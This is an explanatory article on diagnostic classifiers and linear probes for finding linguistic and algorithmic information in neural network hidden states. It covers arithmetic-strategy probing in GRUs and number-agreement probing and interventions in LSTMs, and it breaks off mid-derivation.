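# Diagnostic classifiers and linear probes for linguistic and algorithmic structure in neural networks

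## What is a probe, and how is one trained?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the internal numbers of a larger neural network. The larger network is already trained and stays fixed while the probe learns. In language research, the property is usually grammatical, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. In work on algorithms, it may be an intermediate result of a calculation. If the probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training data, the internal numbers carry information about that property. Some papers use an earlier name for probes, "diagnostic classifiers".

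Probes are useful because people cannot read a network's internal numbers directly. A network that predicts the next word may continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". This follows the English rule of number agreement, which requires a singular verb for a singular subject and a plural verb for a plural one. The output alone doesn't show how the network arrived at it. The network's internal state at the word "cabinet" might contain a record of the plural subject "keys", or the training text might simply have contained many similar phrases. Researchers can use a probe to look for such a record in the internal state.

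### Hidden states

A neural network for language turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes further vectors from it. The vector it computes at one layer for one word or time step is called a hidden state or representation, and often has several hundred numbers or more. The three kinds of network that matter most here produce hidden states differently.

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries its hidden state forward. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, give the simplest version as

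h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

where x_t is the vector for the current word, h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state, and training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Whatever passes from "keys" to the verb has to pass through h, and every new word recomputes all of it.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the memory cell. Gates control what enters and leaves the cell. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current word and the previous hidden state. In the usual LSTM, the forget gate multiplies the old contents of the cell, the input gate multiplies the new values before the network adds them to the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. If the forget gate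 stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 for a number in the cell, that number stays almost unchanged over many words.

Today's large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer processes all the words of a passage in parallel. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each word's vector with a weighted average of information from other words, using weights that depend on the vectors. In models that generate text, a word's vector draws only on that word and the ones before it. A small feedforward network then transforms each word's vector individually. A transformer with twelve layers yields twelve hidden states for every word, and a researcher can probe each layer separately.

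### From labelled sentences to an accuracy figure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hidden state just before the verb encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. They collect sentences and label each one "singular" or "plural" according to its subject. They then freeze the network's weights, run it on every sentence, and store the hidden state at the word before the verb together with the label. The probe receives only these stored vectors as input.

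The researcher trains the probe on one part of this collection and holds back the rest for testing. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) drew their training examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and kept 25,000 for development and 25,000 for testing. Much smaller sets can be enough for a simple property.

For a property with two values, the standard probe is logistic regression:

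p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w · h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z = w · h + b into a probability between 0 and 1.

In this invented example, the hidden state has only two numbers, w = (2, −1), b = 0, and p is the probability of "plural". For the state (1.0, 0.5), the sum is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so p = sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82 and the probe predicts "plural". For the state (0.2, 1.4), the sum is 0.4 − 1.4 = −1.0, so p = sigmoid(−1.0) ≈ 0.27 and the probe predicts "singular".

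Training looks for values of w and b that make the probe's error small. Error is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. If the state (1.0, 0.5) came from a sentence with a plural subject, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the subject were singular, the loss would be −ln 0.18, or about 1.7. An optimiser adjusts w and b in small steps to lower the average loss over the training set. With more than two labels, the probe has a row of weights for each label and a softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that training the probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

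Alain and Bengio also insist that the probe must never influence the network. If the probe's error signal updated the network's weights, the network would start learning the property, and the probe would no longer measure what the network had learned without it. They compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points of a system.

A probe's accuracy on held-out data should be compared with a baseline. The simplest is the majority class, which means always predicting the label that was most common in training. This can be hard to beat. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) predicted yes-or-no facts about cities, such as whether a given region contains them, from the vectors for the cities' names. The model's accuracy was 0.99, but the majority class scored 0.97 because most of the facts were false of most cities. For countries,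 the model's accuracy was 0.90 and the baseline's was 0.86. The gap for countries was wider on the F-score, which rewards finding the rare positive cases. The model scored 0.51 and the baseline 0.13.

### Linear and MLP probes

Logistic regression is a linear probe because its prediction depends only on a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. In the two-number example, the points where the sum equals zero form a straight line, with "plural" on one side and "singular" on the other. For a real hidden state, the boundary is a flat surface in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

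High accuracy from a linear probe is therefore also evidence about the geometry of the vector space. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, proved that a linear classifier with one scoring function per class divides the space into convex regions, one for each class. If two vectors both score highest for "noun", so does any point between them, because the scores are linear and the point's score for every class mixes theirs in the same proportion. So if the probe succeeds, the members of each class lie in a single region. Köhn considered this "a fairly strong statement about the structure of the vector space".

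An MLP probe (multilayer perceptron) has one or more hidden layers of its own and can learn boundaries that bend. In another invented example, plural subjects give the states (0, 0) and (1, 1), while singular subjects give (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line separates the plural states from the singular ones. An MLP probe can first compute two new numbers, max(0, h₁ − h₂) and max(0, h₂ − h₁). Both are zero for the plural states, and exactly one of them is 1 for the singular states. A weighted sum with both weights set to −4 and a constant of 2 then gives "plural" a probability of 0.88 for the plural states and 0.12 for the singular ones.

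This extra power is also a problem with MLP probes, because the probe's own computation contributes to its accuracy. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear model because they wanted the probe to read out information that was already there, not to perform complex computations itself. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2022) notes that several studies got higher accuracy from more complex probes but the same ranking of the networks under study. He adds that the ranking can change under other measures, such as selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones.

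A probe's input depends on the property being predicted. To predict a word's part of speech, a probe needs only that word's hidden state. For a relation, such as whether one word is the subject of another, the researcher usually joins the two words' vectors into one. A linear probe is weak here because it adds a separate score for each word and has no term that depends on both together. For a property of a whole sentence, the input is a single sentence vector, such as the average of the word vectors or the final hidden state of an LSTM.

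Adi and colleagues mixed these formats. Their probe for sentence length took the sentence vector and predicted which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into. The probe for word content took the sentence vector joined to the vector of one word, and predicted whether that word occurred in the sentence. The probe for word order took the sentence vector and two word vectors, and predicted which word came first. When the absent words in the content task came from the whole corpus, the models tended to memorise which words counted as "present" and which as "absent", regardless of the sentence. So the researchers took each absent word from the words that served as positive examples elsewhere in the data.

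### Where the method came from

People had looked inside networks long before 2015, mostly by inspecting single units. They found some that tracked quotation marks or line length, for example. This approach was laborious, and it missed any information spread over many units. A trained classifier can detect such information because it uses the activations of all the units together.

Belinkov dates the first two studies that fit the probing framework to 2015. Both used static word vectors, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. Köhn trained linear classifiers on the vectors of single words in seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense, skipping features that a language or its corpus lacked. Besides the majority baseline, he reported an approximate ceiling, which is the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent label. No probe can do much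 better than this, because a word like "put" can be present or past but has only one static vector. Classifiers trained on the better vectors came close to the ceiling.

Gupta and colleagues probed for facts rather than grammar. They trained logistic regression on vectors for countries and cities and tested it on places absent from the training data. The model predicted international calling codes well because the codes follow geography, with those that begin with 2 belonging mostly to Africa. It did worse than a baseline that always guessed the average on countries' numeric ISO codes, which roughly follow alphabetical order. Probes recover properties that affect how people write about a thing, sometimes indirectly, through a correlated property.

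In 2016 several groups moved from probing words to probing sentences and the internal states of running networks. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) built sentences in which the same words appeared in different roles. One task was to tell whether "school" was the agent of the action or the thing acted upon. A classifier trained on vectors from Skip-Thought, a recurrent sentence encoder, reached 91 percent accuracy, while classifiers trained on two kinds of averaged word vectors reached about 48 percent, no better than chance. All three kinds of vectors had allowed 100 percent accuracy when the task was only to detect the word "school". Ettinger and colleagues cautioned that their sentences varied only between active and passive, so a fairly simple rule about word order could have been enough to solve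 the task.

In the same year, as Belinkov recounts, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight classified the hidden states of a neural translation system by grammatical properties to find out how much grammar the system had learned without having it built in. Adi and colleagues tested the vectors of an LSTM trained to reproduce its input. From these vectors, classifiers could predict sentence length with 82 to 87 percent accuracy, given enough dimensions, and word order with up to 91 percent accuracy. Alain and Bengio, who worked on image recognition, proposed linear probes independently of the language researchers.

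The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from the University of Amsterdam. Sara Veldhoen, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema presented the idea at a workshop in 2016 and extended it in the longer paper that contains the recurrent-network equation above. They studied small networks that solved nested arithmetic expressions and trained probes to predict the value that a hypothetical procedure would have to hold at each time step.

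This work all involved word vectors and networks that are tiny by present standards, but the method carried over to transformers with little change. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to 2016 to 2019. They say probing produced a rich catalogue of information present in hidden states, but warn that what we can conclude from its presence still needs careful thought.

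### What high accuracy can mean

Belinkov's survey states the framework formally, which helps to show how much goes into a single accuracy figure. The original network is a function f that maps an input x to an output ŷ, and it learned to do so from a dataset D_O. Its hidden state at layer l is f_l(x). The probe is a second function g, which maps f_l(x) to a predicted property ẑ and learns from its own dataset D_P, made of inputs x with labels z. The network might classify film reviews as positive or negative, for example, while the probe predicts parts of speech. The result is

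PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

and each of the four terms can move it. A different probe, or a different set of labelled sentences, gives another number for the same network. Belinkov imagines a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Besides the majority class, researchers have compared such figures with probes on simpler vectors or on a network with random weights. For an upper limit they have used human performance or a dedicated model trained on the property without any frozen layer.

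The weakest claim a good result can support is that the property is extractable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the hidden states on held-out data. Accuracy clearly above the majority class is enough to show this, at least for sentences like those in the test. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the property is absent, because the probe may have been too simple or had too little data. Adi and colleagues started from the premise that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded in the vector, but immediately softened this to "not encoded in a useful way".

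Whether a probe can extract information also depends more on the information's format than on its quantity. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it cannot contain more information about the input's correct label than that layer did. This is called the data processing inequality. Yet when Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.77 after the eighth block of layers and 0.31 after the sixteenth. The error fell because the network had rearranged information already in the pixels into a form that a weighted sum could use.

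Accuracy alone cannot establish the stronger claim that training made the network represent the property, because probes of untrained networks also do well on some tasks. Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network before training it, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. Adi and colleagues used a probe to predict sentence length from averaged word vectors. It was 45 to 65 percent accurate, against 20 percent for always guessing the most common class, although nobody had trained the averages to encode length. The numbers in word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more words tends to produce a smaller vector, and the probe can use the vector's size to predict length. Accuracy dropped only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one. To attribute a result to training, researchers therefore need to run the same probe on an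 untrained copy of the network and compare the accuracies.

People most want to claim that the network uses the property to produce its output. A probe alone cannot show this, because the network's own task plays no part in the experiment once the researcher has stored the hidden states. Belinkov describes this as a disconnect between the probe g and the network f. For example, a hidden state might contain a value that is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, while every later computation gives that value a weight of zero. A linear probe would predict the subject's number perfectly, but the value would not affect the network's choice between "is" and "are". Choosing a simple probe does not solve this problem. Researchers have to change the value inside the running network, which they call an intervention, and see whether the verb changes too.

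## Can a probe tell which algorithm a network follows?

An algorithm determines what must be in memory at each step of a calculation. If a network follows the algorithm, a probe should be able to find those contents in its hidden states at the corresponding steps. Hupkes and colleagues used this idea to test which of two candidate algorithms better fitted the hidden states, choosing a task simple enough that they could write out both algorithms in full.

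### Networks that solve bracketed sums

The task used arithmetic as a small language whose words are the integers from −10 to 10, the plus and minus signs, and the opening and closing brackets. Each operation has its own pair of brackets, as in ( 10 − ( 5 + 3 ) ), and the meaning of an expression is its value, here 2. The networks had to use the brackets, because ( ( 10 − 5 ) + 3 ) has the same numbers and signs in the same order but equals 8.

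The training set contained 3,000 expressions of each length, with lengths of one, two, four, five and seven numbers. The researchers tested the networks on every length from one to nine, so the structures of expressions with three, six, eight and nine numbers were new to the networks. A nine-number expression is 33 symbols long, because brackets and operators also count as symbols.

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 networks made of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate memory cell. A GRU updates its hidden state by

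h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

where h̃_t is a candidate for the new state, computed from the current symbol and the previous state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Where the update gate z_t is near 1, the old value survives. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the previous state goes into the candidate. Each network's hidden state had 15 numbers, or units. A linear output layer turned the hidden state after the last symbol into an answer, and training reduced the squared error of that answer. The networks never received an intermediate result.

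Most of the GRUs learned the task well, and their error grew slowly as expressions got longer. The researchers also trained 20 simple recurrent networks, which have no gates. Three of these failed even on unseen three-number expressions, and it was unclear how much structure the other 17 had learned.

To find out how the best GRU solved the task, Hupkes and colleagues first plotted the activations of its 15 units as it processed three expressions. The first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the next number switched from being added to being subtracted, but the output layer gave the twelfth hardly any weight. The last unit seemed to respond to minus signs, among other things, and the tenth might have been tracking how far the effect of a minus extends. Checking these clues by eye over thousands of expressions was not feasible.

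### Two strategies, symbol by symbol

The recursive strategy computes the value of each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the result so far, together with the sign that will join it to the new bracket, and starts again from zero. At a closing bracket, it retrieves the stored result and sign and combines them with the value of the bracket just finished. The storage is a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed.

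The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It stores no earlier results, but it has to track whether the next number counts as plus or minus in the whole expression. Hupkes and colleagues call this variable the mode. A minus sign flips the mode and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket puts a copy of the current mode on a stack, and a closing bracket restores that copy.

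The table shows both strategies applied to ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), a worked example from *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (Hupkes, 2020). Each row shows the contents of memory after the symbol on the left has been read, with the newest stored item last.

| Symbol | Recursive: current result | Recursive: stored results and signs | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode | Cumulative: stored signs |
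|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 + | 0 | + | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 + | 5 | + | + |
| − | 5 | 0 + | 5 | − | + |
| ( | 0 | 0 +, 5 − | 5 | − | +, − |
| ( | 0 | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 5 | − | +, −, − |
| 2 | 2 | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 3 | − | +, −, − |
| − | 2 | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 3 | + | +, −, − |
| 3 | −1 | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 6 | + | +, −, − |
| ) | −1 | 0 +, 5 − | 6 | − | +, − |
| + | −1 | 0 +, 5 − | 6 | − | +, − |
| 7 | 6 | 0 +, 5 − | −1 | − | +, − |
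| ) | −1 | 0 + | −1 | − | + |
| ) | −1 | empty | −1 | + | empty |

After the "3", the recursive result is −1, the value of ( 2 − 3 ), and the 5 and its minus sign are stored on the stack. The cumulative total at this point is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because the two minus signs in front of the 3 cancel. The cumulative strategy then subtracts 7 and reaches the final answer, −1, two symbols before the end. The recursive strategy reaches it only when the bracket after the 7 closes and it can subtract 6 from the stored 5.

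### Turning a strategy into probe targets

To test a strategy, the researcher runs it on many expressions and records one of its variables after every symbol. For the example above, the cumulative total gives the targets 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, −1, −1, −1. The recursive result gives 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, 6, −1, −1. The researcher then trains one probe for each list of targets, with the network's 13 hidden states for the same expression as input. These targets are numbers, so the probe is a linear regression whose estimate at step t is w · h_t + b. For the mode, which has only two values, the probe is a classifier. Researchers later used game boards and program states as targets in the same way.

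The method works only if the two lists differ. Both always end with the answer, so all the evidence has to come from earlier steps. In the example, the correlation between the lists is only about −0.08. But in a left-branching expression, where all the brackets open at the start, the two strategies produce identical values at every step. For ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ), both give 0, 0, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, 6, 6. The values differ when a bracket opens after an operator, as in the right-branching ( 5 − ( 2 − 3 ) ), because the recursive result returns to zero and the running total does not.

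Hupkes and colleagues found that, on 5,000 nine-number expressions, the probes' estimates had a correlation with the targets of 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. The prediction errors also favoured the cumulative strategy. A probe for the cumulative mode was 98 to 100 percent accurate on expressions of up to five numbers and 93 percent accurate on those of nine. This result is less decisive than the correlations because the recursive strategy has its own current sign, which often differs from the cumulative mode, and the researchers did not compare the two.

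They concluded that the GRU followed something close to the cumulative strategy and probably did not use a stack of intermediate results. Their case against the recursive strategy depends on the probe being linear. They argued that a linear probe is reasonable for the hidden state because the network's own output layer computes a weighted sum of it. That argument is good for the final answer but weaker for intermediate results, which the network could process through its gates without sending them to the output layer.

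### Where the network departs from the cumulative strategy

The cumulative probes did very well on left-branching expressions and poorly on right-branching ones. The good fit on left-branching expressions cannot favour either strategy, because both have the same target results there, and the poor fit came where the strategies differ most. The evidence for the cumulative strategy therefore comes mainly from expressions that mix the two kinds of branching. Part of the poor fit may reflect the network's own mistakes, since its answers were also much less accurate on right-branching expressions.

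The researchers changed their explanation of this result. In the earlier workshop paper, *Diagnostic Classifiers*, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) called the cumulative strategy "incremental" and considered the result consistent with it. They reasoned that right-branching expressions should be hard because they need a larger stack, while a network can process left-branching ones locally. In the longer paper, Hupkes and colleagues called the same pattern inconsistent with the strategy. The pseudo-code supports the later interpretation. In a right-branching expression such as ( 3 + ( 4 − ( 5 + 1 ) ) ), all the brackets close after the last number, so the stored signs never affect the total. In a left-branching expression, the strategy has to retrieve a stored sign after each closing bracket, so a network that followed the procedure literally should have done better on right-branching expressions.

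In her thesis, Hupkes proposed a third strategy that fits better. Outside the scope of any minus sign, the mode always returns to plus when a bracket closes, so the network doesn't need to store it. The network could start using a stack only when a bracket follows a minus. The stack would then stay mostly empty for left-branching expressions, which would explain why the network does well on them.

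This strategy produces the same running total and mode as the original cumulative strategy. The earlier probes could not distinguish the two, so Hupkes needed new targets. She trained probes to predict whether the current symbol lies within the reach of at least one minus, and how many brackets still have to close before that reach ends. Both worked well for virtually all the GRUs and for a set of LSTMs she had trained on the same task. She took this as confirmation of the shortcut.

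The new probes support it, but a full stack of signs would contain the same information, because the stored signs and the current mode together determine whether a minus is in force and how many brackets remain before it ends. A sharper test would probe for something that only the full stack has to record, such as the total number of open brackets.

Hupkes also used these probes to study single units. The probe for the reach of a minus sign had large weights on several units, which suggested a distributed representation. But when she set all its weights except one to zero, a single unit was enough for almost perfect accuracy in both the best GRU and the best LSTM.

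The probe's estimates also change differently from the cumulative total over the course of an expression. In the example, the total stays at 5 for four symbols and then jumps to 3, while the estimates from the GRU changed at every symbol and moved smoothly between values. A smooth curve can still have a correlation of 0.95 with a stepped one, because correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together. Veldhoen and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote that a strategy with more gradual accumulation would fit better. They also found relatively large errors on some of the shortest expressions, which again suggests that the network did not follow the written procedure exactly.

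### How much a better fit can establish

Probes can test and compare the strategies a researcher proposes, but they cannot find new ones, which Hupkes lists among the limits of the method. A correlation of 0.95 against 0.52 is good evidence that the hidden states track something like the running total. But any other procedure that keeps a similar quantity would also score well, and the shortcut with the smaller stack would score identically.

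Another possibility is that the network has learned to keep a good guess at the final answer at every step, by whatever means, rather than to carry out the cumulative procedure. The numbers run symmetrically from −10 to 10, so if all are equally likely, those still to come average zero, and the running total is the best available guess. The probe's targets would therefore be the same in both cases.

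Even so, comparing two strategies is better than testing one. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, as it solved expressions with three numbers and two operators. The probes predicted the intermediate result well from almost every layer. But a sum such as 3 + 4 is a weighted sum of its two numbers, so a linear probe can do the addition itself if a hidden state contains both numbers in linear form. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without a rival hypothesis that predicts a different value.

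Researchers can make the test stricter by predicting the layer at which each result should become available. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to follow a set of objects through 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. Every correct algorithm produces the same orders, so the researchers worked out how many orders each algorithm would have ready at each layer. An algorithm that handles one rearrangement per layer would have about six ready at layer six. One that combines neighbouring rearrangements, then pairs of those combinations, doubles the number with each layer and would have about 64. A variant of the second algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, and a probe should be able to detect that result in early layers.

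Li and colleagues paired these probes with interventions. They copied hidden states from one run of a model into another and checked whether the output changed accordingly, since each algorithm predicts a different pattern of effects. Some models matched the doubling algorithm and others its odd-or-even variant, and probing and intervention gave the same classification. Two such models sometimes differed only in the order of their training data, so it is risky to generalise from one network, such as the best GRU. Li and colleagues describe a match with the predicted patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" for showing that a model implements an algorithm.

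*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) extends the comparison to four families of candidate algorithms for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. It probes and intervenes on the same directions in the hidden state, so it can directly compare what a probe can extract with what affects the output.

The two can come apart even when an algorithm's intermediate values are easy to extract. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The position D says which digit to return, counting from zero on the right, and the answer is

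⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

that is, divide N by B^D, drop the fraction, and take the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, this gives 15. The models were right on 99.8 percent of held-out problems. At the token for D, linear probes extracted B^D almost perfectly, and they accounted for 96 percent of the variation in N / B^D. A natural conclusion would be that the model calculates the quotient there and passes it on to the positions that produce the answer.

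Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what those output positions received from the D token with what the token would have supplied for a different problem. If the token had been supplying the quotient, a change in N, B or D should have altered the answer. When the other problem differed only in N or only in B, every answer stayed the same. When it differed only in D, 99.8 percent of the answers switched to those of the other problem. The output positions were therefore using the token for information about D, although its hidden states also contained the quotient. Probes could also recover the intermediate values to a substantial degree from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained ones. Darade and Thorat do not rule out that the models calculate the formula at the output positions, where N, B and D arrive by mostly separate routes.

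## How does an LSTM keep track of a singular or plural subject?

For bracketed arithmetic, researchers could list every value that a candidate algorithm keeps in memory. Nobody can do this for English as a whole, but almost any procedure for number agreement has to store whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can probe for this information at every word from the subject to the verb.

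Agreement also tests whether a network is sensitive to sentence structure, because a verb agrees with its subject, which may not be the nearest noun. In "The roses in the vase by the door are red", the singular nouns "vase" and "door" are both closer to the verb than the plural subject "roses". Nouns like these, which come between the subject and verb and differ from the subject in number, are called attractors. A network that copied the number of the most recent noun would do well on most English sentences but fail whenever that noun was an attractor. People sometimes make this mistake too, writing "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

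### How often LSTMs choose the right verb

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a 50-unit LSTM to read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It learned from about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences and made errors on 0.83 percent of 1.21 million others. But a second LSTM that received only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong 4.2 percent of the time. Most sentences are easy, so a low overall error rate is weak evidence that a network has learned any structure.

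On sentences with four attractors, the full LSTM was wrong 17.6 percent of the time, while the error rate of networks that received only nouns reached 84 percent. The full LSTM relied heavily on function words. When a relative clause contained one attractor, its error rate was 9.9 percent if a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25 percent if no such word did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

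These LSTMs were trained directly on the agreement task. A language model learns only to predict the next word, so Linzen and colleagues tested one by checking whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. It made errors on 6.78 percent of sentences overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A much larger Google model, with about a billion parameters, was wrong on 28.5 percent of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to teach an LSTM agreement.

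Better-trained models soon overturned this conclusion. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text in four languages. On the English sentences from the earlier study, their model did far better than the Google model and came close to the LSTM trained directly on the task. They attributed this to careful tuning but did not establish which differences mattered.

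A model could also use meaning to choose the right verb form. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To prevent this, the researchers replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They made nine nonsense versions of each original sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct choices and, for comparison, includes a simple model that counts sequences of up to five words.

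| Language | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense sentences | Five-word model, nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers scored 94.5 percent on the original Italian sentences and 88.4 percent on the nonsense ones, only about three points higher than the LSTM on each.

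The English averages are based on only 41 original sentences and combine two constructions with opposite results. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6 percent on the original sentences to 68.7 percent on the nonsense ones. In the other construction, where two verbs joined by a conjunction had to match, as "presents" and "states" do above, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 82.5 percent, probably because the random replacements removed some ambiguous words. The English model therefore relied on meaning for subject-verb agreement much more than the overall drop of seven points suggests.

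A network that matches human accuracy doesn't necessarily process sentences as people do. In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, Linzen and Leonard (2018) found that relative clauses increased the error rates of recurrent networks but reduced those of people. Additional attractors raised error rates only in the networks.

### Ten probes in one network

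Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to find out where the English model of Gulordava and colleagues keeps the subject's number. The model has two layers of 650 units each. At every word, each layer updates its memory cell c and hidden state h as follows:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, c̃ is the candidate for new content, and ⊙ multiplies vectors element by element, as in the GRU equation. In each layer, h, c and the three gates might carry information about grammatical number. The researchers trained a linear probe for each of these five vectors in both layers, ten probes in all, on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. They labelled every word with the number of the main verb, singular or plural.

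They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the language model went on to favour the correct verb and on sentences where it favoured the wrong one. The table shows mean accuracy over all words; guessing would give 0.50.

| Vector | First layer, right verb | First layer, wrong verb | Second layer, right verb | Second layer, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
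| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Number was easier to extract from the second layer, which feeds the model's output. On that layer's hidden state, the probe scored 0.90 when the model chose the right verb and 0.62 when it chose the wrong one. This difference suggests that the model uses the number information, since a probe reading information the model did not use would have no particular reason to do worse when the verb was wrong. It is still only a correlation, because a confusing sentence could separately damage unused information and the verb choice. The test sets were also small, with between 50 and about 100 sentences each.

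The probe's accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb. It fell at the attractor, where it also diverged between sentences in which the LSTM chose the right verb form and those in which it chose the wrong one. Sentences without an attractor showed no such divergence. They are also a weaker test, because a probe can succeed on them by detecting the number of the nearest noun.

### Training at one word and testing at another

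If a probe's accuracy drops between the subject and the verb, the model may have lost the information or started to encode it differently. Suppose a plural subject first raises one value in the hidden state and, two words later, raises a different value instead. A probe trained at the subject would fail two words later, but one trained at the later word would succeed.

Giulianelli and colleagues separated these possibilities with a method from neuroscience, the temporal generalisation matrix. They chose sentences with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6, and trained a separate probe on the second layer's memory cell at each step. They tested every probe at every step and arranged the accuracies in a square grid. The diagonal shows whether a probe can extract number at the step it was trained on. The other cells show whether it also works at other steps, which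 it should if the LSTM encodes number the same way throughout.

When the model chose the right verb, probes tested at the same step they were trained on were highly accurate throughout, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The probes trained at the subject and at the verb worked poorly at other steps, but those trained at the steps in between worked well on one another's data. The researchers inferred that the LSTM has a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" code for carrying the number forward. The probe trained at step 4, just after the attractor, generalised best.

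When the model chose the wrong verb, accuracy was already lower at the first two steps, before any attractor had appeared. So part of the problem seems to be that the model encoded the subject badly from the start. This fits some of the mistakes Linzen and colleagues had found by hand, such as those with "aircraft", which has the same form in the singular and plural.

After the attractor, accuracy in these sentences fell below chance, most likely because the state now encoded the attractor's number, which is always the opposite of the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues took the drop to mean that the states no longer contained information about the subject's number, but a two-way probe would then score near chance, not reliably below it.

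### Changing the state at the subject

Giulianelli and colleagues next tested whether the LSTM uses the information the probes had found. They ran it on the English sentences of Gulordava and colleagues and stopped it just after the subject. A probe then predicted the verb's number from the current state. The researchers changed the state slightly in the direction that would reduce the probe's error relative to the correct label, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual. They did this to the hidden state and the memory cell in both layers, with a separate probe for each.

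For a logistic-regression probe with cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the error with respect to the hidden state is (p − y)w. As before, p is the probability of "plural" and w holds the probe's weights, while y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. With the step size of 0.5 that the researchers chose, the new state is

h_new = h + 0.5 (y − p) w

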